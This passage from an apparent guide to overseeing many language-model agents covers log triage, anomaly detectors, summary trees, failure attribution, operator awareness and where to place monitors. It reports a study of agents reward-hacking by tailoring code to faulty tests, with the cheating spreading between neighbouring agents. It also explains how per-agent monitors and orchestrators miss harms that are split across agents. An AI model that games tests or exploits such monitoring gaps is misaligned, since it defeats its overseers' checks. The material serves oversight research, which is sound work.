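But suppose a summary has removed the failure from A's context, so that A honestly reports a successful backup. For the fourth step, the overseer could ask another agent to restore the table from last night's backup on a separate machine, which would fail and contradict A's report. For the fifth, the overseer would look up the backup in the trace and find the failed span. Neither check depends on what A remembers, though a false report about something that left no record could still go unnoticed. Making the orchestrator a permanent monitor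 or having agents report their peers' misconduct would raise further problems of trust. To save the table, the overseer only has to postpone the release until the 22:00 backup has finished and someone has successfully restored the table from it.

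## Reading more logs than a person can read

An overseer who knows which span to open can check A's report on the backup in a minute. To find a problem that no agent has reported, the overseer has to go through the logs. The 1,000 agents in the earlier team made 200 model calls each, and their logs contain 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 10,000 hours to read them, or about five years of full-time work. Language models can do much of the reading, as they did for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Someone still has to decide what the models look for, what they pass on and which logs a person opens.

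### Rules and anomaly detection

A rule is a fixed test that software applies to every record, such as checking that each approval to delete a table links to a successful backup. Rules take very little computation and give the same result every time, but each one catches only a problem that somebody anticipated. They also depend on consistent records. Wang and colleagues point out that logs with the same structure can still differ in meaning. If one agent framework counts every attempt as a retry and another counts only repeated attempts, a limit of five retries will give different results for agents that behave identically.

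In anomaly detection, a program learns what normal runs look like and flags those that differ, so nobody has to describe the problem in advance. LumiMAS, the monitoring system by Solomon and colleagues, uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. The autoencoders are trained only on normal runs, so they reconstruct unfamiliar runs less accurately, and a large error raises an alarm. One autoencoder receives figures such as each agent's running time and token count, another receives a numerical representation of what the models wrote, and a third combines the two.

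The researchers recorded over 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested the detectors on 200 other logs, half of which contained a fault. The combined detector classified 75% of logs correctly on average, but the results depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Faulty runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 84% | 24% |
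| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False entries in a database | 61% | 65% |
| Average of all seven tests | 77% | 27% |

The malicious web pages trapped agents in long loops, which changed the running times and token counts. False database entries mostly change what agents write, and in that test the detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. The text-only autoencoder did better on the false entries, with 72% accuracy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model used as a judge, reached 80%, but it flagged 87% of the normal runs in the web-page test. To get good results, an overseer has to choose a detector that suits the fault they expect, which gives up some of the advantage over rules.

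Faults are also much rarer in real use than in the test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty. At the average rates in the table, the detector flags about 8 of them along with 264 normal runs, so only 3% of the alarms are real. Solomon and colleagues then have a language model classify each alarm, which removes about 60% of the false alarms but would still leave more than 100 in this example.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, find the same problem with a different detector. When 1% of runs fail and the detector flags 10% of the successful ones, 6% of the runs it flags have actually failed. They recommend ranking runs by score, so that a reviewer starts with the most suspicious run and continues as long as time allows.

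Their detector compares a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action, with those from successful runs. Given a failed run and a successful one, it ranks the failed run as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 64% for ranking by transcript length. The test used single agents that served simulated airline and shop customers, and only 64 of the 660 runs were successful. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

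Anomaly detection would probably miss the danger in the release example, because failed backups and table deletions both occur in normal runs. It can also stop detecting a fault that spreads. LumiMAS needs retraining when an application changes, and if the fault is already common in the new training data, the detector will learn to treat it as normal.

### Search and clustering

Overseers can use search to answer questions that come up after the logs exist. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to search agent transcripts for behaviour that the user describes in ordinary words. An overseer might ask for every case in which an agent worked around a permission error, even if no two agents used the same wording. However, a thorough search of the 1,000 logs means reading all 200 million tokens again for each new question.

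Clustering groups similar logs, so a person can read a few from each group. If 940 agents finished normally, 45 stopped at a failed test and 15 asked for access to the payroll database, the overseer might read three logs from each group and then the other twelve from the payroll group. Docent can also cluster search results.

Clustering groups similar log entries, but facts that are dangerous together may have little in common. In the release example, it would put A's failed backup with other failed backups and B's script with other migrations. A search for the table's name would find both if the two agents used the same name for it.

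*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated runs of one task by what the agents had found out at each stage. For example, two runs reach the same milestone when both have extracted a database's structure, even if one used a script and the other read the documentation. This shows where a failed run diverged from the successful ones, but it requires several runs of the same task, and a company usually releases a given version only once.

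### A tree of summaries

A tree of summaries condenses the logs in stages until the result fits on one page. For the 1,000 agents above, each with a log of 200,000 tokens, it could work like this:

1. Software cuts each log into ten pieces, and a model summarises every piece in 500 tokens. This produces 10,000 summaries.
2. A model condenses each agent's ten summaries into one of 500 tokens, which leaves 1,000.
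3. Software sorts the agents into groups of ten that worked on the same subject, and a model writes one summary per group, which leaves 100.
4. A model does the same for every ten groups, which leaves 10.
5. A final call condenses those into a single page of 500 tokens.

This takes 11,111 model calls, which read about 206 million tokens. More than 97% of those tokens come from the original logs, so the upper levels add little to the total. The overseer reads the top page, picks a statement that needs checking and follows it down through the group and agent levels to the original text.

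The top page has one token for every 400,000 in the logs, so the summaries leave out nearly everything. In the release example, the summary of the relevant piece of A's log might state that last night's backup failed and that A queued a retry. A's own summary might shorten this to "one failed job, retry scheduled", and the group's summary might omit it. B's deletion would be summarized in the same way. A model must read the facts from A, B and C together to see the danger, so all three have to stay in the summaries until their branches meet.

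Suppose each summary has a 70% chance of keeping a minor-looking fact. If A, B and C are in the same group, their facts have to survive two rounds of summarising before one model sees them all. Each fact has a 0.7² = 49% chance of surviving, and all three together have about a 12% chance. If their branches meet only at the top, the facts have to survive four rounds, and the chance for all three falls to 1.4%. Sorting by subject therefore helps a great deal, but even then the summaries would drop at least one of the three facts about 88% of the time.

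*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related structure. One model divides the log of a failed run into actions, summarises each action, notes which steps it covers and links it to later actions that reused its results. A second model then looks for the mistake. It found the right step in 46.4% of cases with the raw log alone, 50.4% with the summaries and the whole log in one prompt, and 55.2% when it could move through the summaries and open the original steps as needed. The difference between the last two results is only six of 125 logs, and the logs were short. In a version that used Claude Sonnet 4, the second model answered from the summaries alone in fewer than 2% of cases, so the summaries mainly helped it decide which steps to open.

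A simpler index avoids the risk of misleading summaries. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses one for the log of a single run. The reader first sees only details such as step numbers and agent names, and has to open a step to learn what happened in it. With 200,000 steps, such an index would give the reader little idea of where to start.

### How weak evidence adds up

The hardest facts to preserve in a summary are those that mean almost nothing on their own. Suppose 20 agents use a storage system that may be failing. Each agent's log has a 30% chance of containing a retry if the storage is failing and a 20% chance if it is healthy, so seeing a retry in one log multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.5. If the probability of a fault was 0.1% before anyone read the logs, one retry raises it to about 0.15%, and most summarisers would reasonably ignore the retry.

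If only the state of the storage connects the logs, their ratios multiply, as the odds from the three sensors did:

| Logs read, all with a retry | Combined evidence for a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 5.5% |
| 20 | about 3,300 to 1 | 77% |

Now suppose each of the 20 summaries leaves out its retry as too minor to mention. A reader who assumes there were no retries will become more confident that the storage is healthy. A log without a retry favours healthy storage by 80 to 70, and 20 of them favour it by about 14 to 1. The reader would put the chance of a fault at 0.007%, while someone who read the original logs would put it at 77%. As in a hidden profile, nobody made an obvious mistake, because each retry was unimportant by itself.

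The number of logs without a retry matters too. If the overseer reads 100 logs and 20 contain a retry, the retry rate is what healthy storage would produce. The 80 logs without a retry outweigh the 20 with one, and together the 100 logs favour healthy storage by about 13 to 1. A summary that mentions "20 retries" without the total could therefore mislead the reader.

Correlated logs are weaker evidence than independent ones. If all 20 agents share a network connection and one interruption caused every retry, the 20 logs count as about one, and the probability of a fault stays near 0.15%. If four separate interruptions each affected five agents, the logs count as about four, which raises the probability to 0.5%. Before multiplying, the overseer has to check whether the events have a common cause, so the summaries must preserve when each event happened and which connection the agent was using.

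### What a summary has to keep

Two summaries of A's log can both be accurate and still differ greatly in value to an overseer:

- "Managed backups. One temporary failure, retry scheduled. No open problems."
- "41 jobs, 1 failed: database backup, yesterday 22:00 (span 03). Retry due today 22:00 (span 04)."

The second is hardly longer, but the next reader can learn from it what failed, when, out of how many jobs, and where to check. It also leaves out the verdict "no open problems", which A's log alone is not enough evidence for.

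A summary should list every failure and every irreversible action, even if the agent treats the matter as settled. It should refer to each object by the same name that the other summaries use. Minor events can be reported as counts, as long as the summary gives the number of records behind each count. The summary should state whether each important claim came from a tool's result or from another agent, so that the overseer doesn't mistake one source for several. It should mention any part of the log that the model didn't read.

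Software can extract most of the counts, times and identifiers directly from the spans, which leaves less for a model to get wrong. The five developers Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted to start with an overview but insisted on access to the original logs.

### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

After a failure, the overseer needs to find out which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. The decisive step is the earliest one where correcting the error would have turned the failure into a success. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task, contains 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from software-assembled teams and 58 from hand-built teams. Naagarajan and Streif report that the benchmark's original accuracies in identifying the decisive step were 25.5% on one set of logs and 8.8% on the other.

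Results have improved considerably since then. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, have a model identify which earlier steps each decision relied on and then check whether the agent used that information correctly. *ReCast* (2026) trains a system to represent each step so that the decisive one is easier to pick out. The table compares both papers' results with those of Bakish and colleagues.

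| Method | Software-assembled teams: agent | Software-assembled teams: step | Hand-built teams: agent | Hand-built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| *ReCast* | – | 45.4% | – | 33.3% |

The ranking differs between the two sets, and some gaps are tiny, such as the one-log difference between 29.3% and 31.0% on the hand-built teams. Bakish and colleagues also list a rival system, CHIEF, that named the right agent in 72.4% of the hand-built teams' logs.

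Scores are much higher when researchers insert the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays part of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. On 811 of them, Guo and colleagues found the right step 80.9% of the time, only slightly above the 78.7% from asking the same model directly about the whole log. They first had to remove a field that revealed the inserted step in 636 of the 811 logs. Errors that arise naturally are probably harder to spot, so the lower scores on those errors are a better guide for an overseer.

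Naming the step is harder than naming the agent partly because there are more steps to choose from. If four agents take ten steps each, a random guess is right 25% of the time for the agent and 2.5% for the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an answer can name the wrong step but the right agent if that agent acted more than once. In one of Bakish and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 read raw logs, and 76% of its wrong answers still named the right agent.

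Errors also reappear in later steps. Guo and colleagues describe a team that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Every step that repeats "Quincy" contains the error, so to find where it began, a reader has to compare each step with the information it was based on. When the researchers added this comparison to a map of which earlier steps each step relied on, step accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of logs where they tested it.

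Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for the point at which success became impossible, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, and the researchers marked the point where it gave up. As a result, on one set of shop runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time without reading anything. Such a rule doesn't account for the 2026 scores on Who&When, because always naming the first step is right for only 16% of the logs from software-assembled teams. But an overseer should compare any attribution tool's score with that of such a rule before trusting it.

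*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that models seem worse at attribution than they are because benchmarks accept only one cause per failure. In the release example, a successful backup, a script that kept the table, or a later release would each have saved the data, so naming only one cause would leave out two of the three ways to prevent a similar loss.

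An attribution tool is most useful for suggesting where to start reading. Bakish and colleagues' method picked a step within three of the marked one in 84% of the software-assembled teams' logs. But those logs averaged only 7.5 turns, so a window of three steps either side can cover most of one. The result doesn't show that the method would be as precise in a log with hundreds of steps.

### Choosing which logs to read

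An overseer who has found one problem can use it to choose which logs to read next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that write programs. Each task came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned whatever the faulty test expected.

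In the most relevant part of the study, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents that either stayed silent or warned others about the test. In half of the networks, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and in the other half the links were random.

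When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the remaining 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At these rates, reading the logs of 20 agents with a cheating neighbour would reveal about nine cheaters, while reading the logs of 20 agents without one would reveal less than one on average, with a 67% chance of finding none.

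This strategy requires a record of who read whose work, such as the links that a file store can add to traces. A cheat that somebody has already rejected also belongs on the list of starting points. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. All the agents in the networks used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 44% is also an average over rounds and networks. If some networks had more cheating for reasons unrelated to neighbours, combining them would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

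The logs of a cheater's neighbours also don't give a fair picture of the whole team. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a cheating neighbour and the same rates apply. About 44 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900 cheat, which is 6% of the team. An overseer who read only those 100 logs might conclude that nearly half the team was cheating.

Following links can also miss cheating that starts independently. When Vaid told teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. An overseer should therefore read some logs at random. Five random logs from an unconnected part of the team have an 83% chance of including at least one cheater if 30% of the agents there are cheating, but only about a 10% chance if 2% are.

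Vaid's method of finding cheats is a good model for dividing the work. Software flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then read all of those plus a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. An overseer whose rules flag 50 of 1,000 logs could likewise read those 50 and a random 95 of the other 950. If 3 of the 95 contain a problem, the rules have probably missed about 30. If none do, the rules may still have missed some. Even if 28 of the 950 unflagged logs contained a problem, a 10% sample would include none of them about one time in twenty.

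## Keeping a human operator aware of many agents

Sampling logs helps an overseer who can investigate after the fact, but a person who may have to stop a release at 18:00 needs to know what the team is doing while it works. Researchers who study how people operate complex machines call this knowledge situation awareness.

### Two accounts of awareness

Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the release example, an operator who reads that last night's backup failed has reached the first level. An operator who realises that the table has no other copy has reached the second, and one who foresees that the release will destroy the data at 18:00 has reached the third. A dashboard that lists each agent's latest status mainly supports the first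 level. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, singles out the third as both important and difficult.

A rival account places awareness in the whole system of people and machines. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, give the example of a fire crew. When a gas analyser shows that fumes in a building have passed a threshold, the firefighter carrying it decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander responds correctly without seeing the reading. In this account, the analyser is "aware" only in the sense that it holds relevant information.

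On this view, team members need compatible pictures of the situation, but these can differ because their jobs differ. Stanton and colleagues warn that aiming for one shared picture could direct people's attention to the wrong parts of the task. They also propose that a system can contain knowledge of who knows what, so that each member can find a fact when they need it.

Endsley has replied that the critics misunderstood the three-level model, and Wickens largely agrees. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) are more conciliatory in *State-Of-Science*, concluding that no single approach fits every problem.

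The two accounts lead to different displays. A designer following Endsley puts all the facts needed to foresee the loss on one operator's screen, arranged so that the consequence is easy to see. A designer following the distributed account gives each person a narrower view, a directory of who holds which facts, and a way to send warnings to whoever can act.

The fire commander could act on a pause in a doorway because the firefighter had already drawn the conclusion, but in the release example, no one can draw a conclusion from A's failed backup without combining it with what B and C know. Someone who can cancel the release therefore has to reach Endsley's third level for this one outcome. For most other facts about the team, that person only needs to know where to look.

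### How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can supervise at a required standard of work. The basic estimate depends on neglect time, which is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance suffers, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to attend to it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

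If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to ten others while it works. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11.

The operator can reach this number only if each agent needs help exactly when the operator becomes free. Suppose instead that both times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution standard in queueing theory. With 11 agents, an agent waits an average of 4.3 minutes for the operator, although the operator is idle 16% of the time. To keep the average wait below one minute, the operator can supervise at most five agents.

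Switching between agents also takes time. If the operator needs a minute to recall what an agent was doing, each interaction takes 3 minutes instead of 2, and the fan-out falls to seven. Dependence between agents can lower the fan-out further. If the operator has to read what three other agents have done before answering a question, at one minute each, the interaction takes 5 minutes and the fan-out is five. Meanwhile, the agent waiting for the answer may hold up others that need its results.

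Even a correct fan-out measures only how many agents an operator can keep working. The release team's four agents are well within that limit, but an operator could answer all their questions promptly without ever comparing what A, B and C know.

### What people can tell from part of a swarm

Experiments on robot swarms, in which many robots follow simple rules and respond to their neighbours, offer evidence on how much an operator needs to see. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 72 people videos of 2,048 simulated robots gathering, travelling together or spreading out, with some of the robots moving at random instead. On average, people could recognise the behaviour even when 85% of the robots were moving at random. They were worse at recognising when every robot was moving at random, so they sometimes saw a pattern where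 there was none.

In a second experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots and drew the area they expected the swarm to cover at the end of a 30-second run. Walker scored each drawing by dividing its overlap with the correct area by the total area the two covered.

| What the display showed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every robot | 50.5% |
| The swarm's centre, an ellipse around the swarm and one around its middle half | 51.2% |
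| A sample of robots from throughout the swarm | 46.9% |
| Up to eight robots from the swarm's edge | 45.5% |

The summary with ellipses worked as well as showing every robot, while showing a few individual robots worked less well. But a summary helps only with questions about the information it keeps. When 21 people steered a swarm past obstacles, those who saw the ellipses judged its position as accurately as those who saw every robot, but its direction less accurately. People did not reliably perform best with the displays they preferred.

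An overseer who opens one agent's log at a time has a much narrower view. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) tested a similar situation in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*. Operators had ten minutes to gather 25 simulated robots into one group in an arena divided by walls. Most operators could connect to only one randomly chosen robot at a time and could not see the whole arena.

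| Operator | Robots in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with a view of the whole arena | 90% |
| Untrained, without it, in the last trial | 51–59% |
| Experts without it | 85% |
| No operator | 42% |

Without the overview, untrained people did no better than a program that issued random commands. The experts spent more time reading sensors and less time moving robots. They waited an average of 43 seconds before their first command, compared with less than 6 seconds for untrained people without the overview. There were only three experts, all from the team that developed the system, so the result shows that people can learn to work with a narrow view, but not how easily they can learn it.

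### When intervening too early does harm

The experts may have benefited from waiting because a swarm needs time to settle. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) use the term neglect benevolence for cases where it helps to leave a swarm alone for a while after a command. In their experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets. Each robot misread a new heading, often by a large angle, and then corrected it by averaging with its neighbours, so every command brought back some error in their headings. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together.

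| Condition | Commands per run | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| 10-second delay each way | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Same delay, with predicted positions on the display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, but they found fewer targets. The experiment therefore supports waiting only as a way to hold a swarm together. Showing predicted positions made up for most of the drop in targets found, which suggests that a display should help operators project what the swarm will do next, Endsley's third level.

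A team of language-model agents may also need time to adjust to a change of plan. If an operator changes the instructions mid-task, one agent may leave its edits unfinished while another continues with the old plan. If a change can wait, it may be better to let the agents reach a checkpoint first. But if the next checkpoint is after 18:00, the operator should stop the release without waiting for it, because the data will be gone by then.

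### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarm supervision outside the laboratory in its OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on the programme's final field exercise, held at a mock town in Kentucky in November 2021. One commander at a time directed ground and air vehicles through a virtual-reality display, without seeing the town directly.

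Wearable sensors and a computer model estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said the overloads lasted only a few minutes at a time and that the commander completed the missions.

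The exercise shows that such supervision is possible, but not that an ordinary operator could do it, because the only two commanders had both helped develop the system. Adams and colleagues also used a workload estimator trained on a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft, and estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it. Low workload doesn't prove awareness either, since an operator can keep it low by approving everything without reading it.

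The commander could handle so many vehicles partly because most commands applied to groups. The team prepared mission plans in advance, the commander started each phase, and software could choose suitable vehicles. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play. The display grouped vehicles that were carrying out the same tactic, so if 100 vehicles formed six groups, the commander had only six things to follow.

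### What carries over to agents that work in text

The ellipses probably won't work as well for language-model agents. An ellipse can describe the positions of 256 similar robots, and a single stray robot rarely matters. Reports such as "the backup failed" and "the script deletes a table" can't be averaged, and one agent's deletion may matter more than everything 999 others do. People can also recognise a swarm's movement at a glance, but they have to read what language-model agents write, and a tree of summaries can leave out the decisive fact.

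Other findings depend less on physical movement. An operator who can see only one agent at a time will probably struggle to direct a team, whether the agents are robots or language models. Grouping agents should help, provided the operator can still see an exception within a group. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020) warns that showing every individual can overload operators as a group grows, and a thousand scrolling logs would probably overload them more than a thousand moving dots. Applying these findings to language-model agents is an inference, because none of the swarm experiments used such agents.

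### Permission requests and divided attention

More direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic also found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

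If one person supervises ten agents that each make 20 requests an hour, they have 18 seconds for each request, even if they do nothing else. Anthropic reduced requests by 84% by letting the agent work freely within a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. The same reduction would leave the operator with 32 requests an hour and almost two minutes for each.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to let routine steps pass and watch for signs that the agent is going off track. Anthropic considers this approach much less likely to work with multi-agent systems. An operator following one of ten agents closely will miss what the other nine are doing.

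Even an attentive operator can approve a harmful combination of actions, because each approval request usually covers only one action. In the release example, an operator could reasonably approve both B's script and the release without learning about the failed backup. A request to approve the release should therefore include the state of the backup and the effects of the script.

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how an engineering leader at the company taught agents to use people's attention sparingly. The agents combined their questions, repeated the necessary background and limited how much each person saw at once. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to choose which messages to pass on to people, and others limit how much work agents do in a day so that people can keep up with reviewing it. This advice comes from the company's experience and includes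 no measurements of how well the practices work. An agent that selects messages can leave out an important one, so the operator should regularly read a random sample of what it held back.

### Building the display

At 17:00 on the day of the release, a useful display could have one panel for the release instead of one for each agent:

| Fact | Source | Last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's backup failed | Backup log, span 03 | 1 minute ago |
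| The migration deletes a table | Script, span 06 | 5 minutes ago |
| The release is at 18:00 | Calendar, span 07 | 1 minute ago |
| The tests passed | Test log, span 08 | 6 hours ago |
| Someone has restored the table from a backup | No report | – |

Grouping by shared goal puts facts from different agents side by side. The panel should also list planned events in order, such as "18:00, delete table" followed by "22:00, next backup". An operator who sees those two lines together can foresee the loss with little reasoning.

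The "no report" entry matters because an operator could mistake an empty space for good news. To show this entry, the software needs a list of expected reports. If two sources disagree, the panel should show both. For example, if A reports a successful backup but the log shows a failure, a majority vote or a single green light would hide the disagreement that the operator needs to investigate.

The age of information matters most for facts that can change. A report that last night's backup failed stays true, but someone could move the release forward at any moment, and a two-hour-old status of "running normally" may be worthless. OFFSET vehicles sometimes lost contact when they had no direct line to the radio station, so the display showed whether each vehicle's data was up to date. An agent display can similarly mark a status as old once the agent misses an expected report.

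The panel should also name the person who can cancel the release and someone who can stand in for them. Otherwise, a warning may reach someone who can't act on it or who assumes somebody else will. Failures of escalation were part of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### Testing what the operator knows

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests awareness by interrupting a task to ask the operator questions. A recording or a simulation is safer for this than a live team, which would keep working while the operator answered.

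1. Before the test, write questions for all three levels and work out the correct answers from the records.
2. Stop the run at a moment the operator can't predict, and hide the display.
3. Ask a selection of the questions. For the release, these could be "Did last night's backup succeed?", "Is there another copy of the table?" and "What will happen to the table at 18:00?"
4. Compare the answers with the state of the team when the run stopped, and then continue the run.

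Scoring each level separately shows what to improve. If operators know that the backup failed but can't say what will happen at 18:00, a timeline will probably help more than additional status reports. The test needs enough questions that operators are unlikely to score well by guessing. With 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses every answer has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right.

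The questions should vary from test to test so that operators don't learn to watch only the facts being tested. Designers should also compare displays by these scores and not just by operators' preferences, since the people in Walker's experiment did not reliably do best with the displays they preferred.

SAGAT measures what one person knows without looking anything up. On the distributed account, an operator who has forgotten the backup's status may still be well prepared if they can find it in ten seconds. A second test can therefore leave the display on and measure how long the operator takes to find the failed backup, recognise the danger and reach someone who can cancel the release. For example, a warning at 17:50 comes too late if those steps take 20 minutes.

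## Choosing where monitors sit and testing what they miss

An operator can act on the failed backup only if a monitor receives that information and passes it on. The overseer can give every agent its own monitor, rely on the orchestrator, watch the stores and gateways that the agents share, read all the records together, or have the agents report on each other. The table compares these five designs on the four kinds of question an overseer may ask, and on cost and delay.

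| Design | Does any agent do X? | Does a total pass a limit? | Do two agents disagree? | Does a combination of facts hold? | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor per agent | Yes | Only with false alarms or missed overruns | No | No | One reading of every log | None, if it checks each action first |
| The orchestrator as monitor | If a subagent reports it | If subagents report their counts | If both report the value | If subagents report every fact | Little beyond the work itself | Until subagents report |
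| A monitor on shared stores and gateways | If X passes through them | Yes, for whatever passes through | If both write the value there | If the store holds every fact | One place to watch | None, if it checks each request first |
| A pooled monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reader connects the facts | Collecting, joining and reading every log | Until the records arrive and the reader finishes |
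| Reports from peers | If another agent notices | Rarely | Often, if the two work together | Only if one agent learns every fact | Investigating false reports | Until an agent notices and someone reads its report |

### A monitor for each agent

This design is best at stopping a single harmful action. Anthropic uses it in Claude Code, where fixed rules allow most actions and a classifier model decides whether to allow or block the rest. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier blocks the deletion because the job may belong to someone else. It needs only the user's request and the agent's action, which are in the same record.

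B's script would pass this check, because nothing in B's record concerns the backup. More generally, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that reviewing each agent separately can miss a harmful task that someone has deliberately divided among them.

A monitor on one agent can help a team with divided knowledge if it checks for confusion. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested this in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, using games modelled on *Guess Who?*. In one version, an agent with a description of the culprit must question another agent, which has descriptions of the suspects, before accusing anyone. In the other version, every agent knows all the suspects but has different facts about the culprit. Any accusation ends the game, so one confused agent can make the whole team lose.

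When an agent names a suspect, the monitor takes the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words and calculates their entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The entropy is zero if all the probability is on one suspect and two bits if it is split evenly among four. A small classifier, trained on finished games, combines the entropy with two related measures and the number of turns to estimate the team's chance of winning. If the estimate is too low, the software clears the conversation and the agents start again.

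With one restart allowed, the win rates of three models from 2024 rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the questioning version and 4 to 7 points in the other. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from allowing Llama 3.1 two restarts in games with 14 suspects. Restarts made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on average. In a third game, agents had to share a stock of fish without exhausting it. The stock survived in 11 of 20 games with the monitor and 7 of 20 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

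Clearing the shared conversation after an alarm raised Qwen 2.5's success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%. When only the agent that had triggered the alarm repeated its step, the rate was 56.6%, probably because the other agent had already read messages containing the mistake. Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms and found false information in 48% of the games, another recognisable problem in 28% and nothing wrong in the rest.

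The release team would not trigger this alarm, because A, B and C are each certain of their own fact and all three are right. The method also needs access to the model's word probabilities and finished tasks with known outcomes. Such tasks are hard to collect if every failure does real damage.

### The orchestrator as monitor

People often assume that the orchestrator already has the global view. In centralised systems, as Yan and colleagues describe them, one agent collects the intermediate results and directs all the others. That agent's record also contains every request it sent, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes it as a natural place to monitor.

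*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the orchestrator's state, in the systems it aims to improve, as the orchestrator's own past decisions and the results that subagents return when they finish. The orchestrator therefore has a much better record of what it asked for than of what happened. It learns nothing about a subagent's work until the subagent stops, and it never learns what the result leaves out.

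Feng and colleagues also calculate what share of problems the orchestrator can respond to in time despite this delay. Suppose a subagent works for 50 steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any of them, and the orchestrator must respond within 5 steps. If the orchestrator receives no report until the end, it can respond in time only to the 10% of problems that arise in the last 5 steps. For a subagent that works for 500 steps, the figure is 1%.

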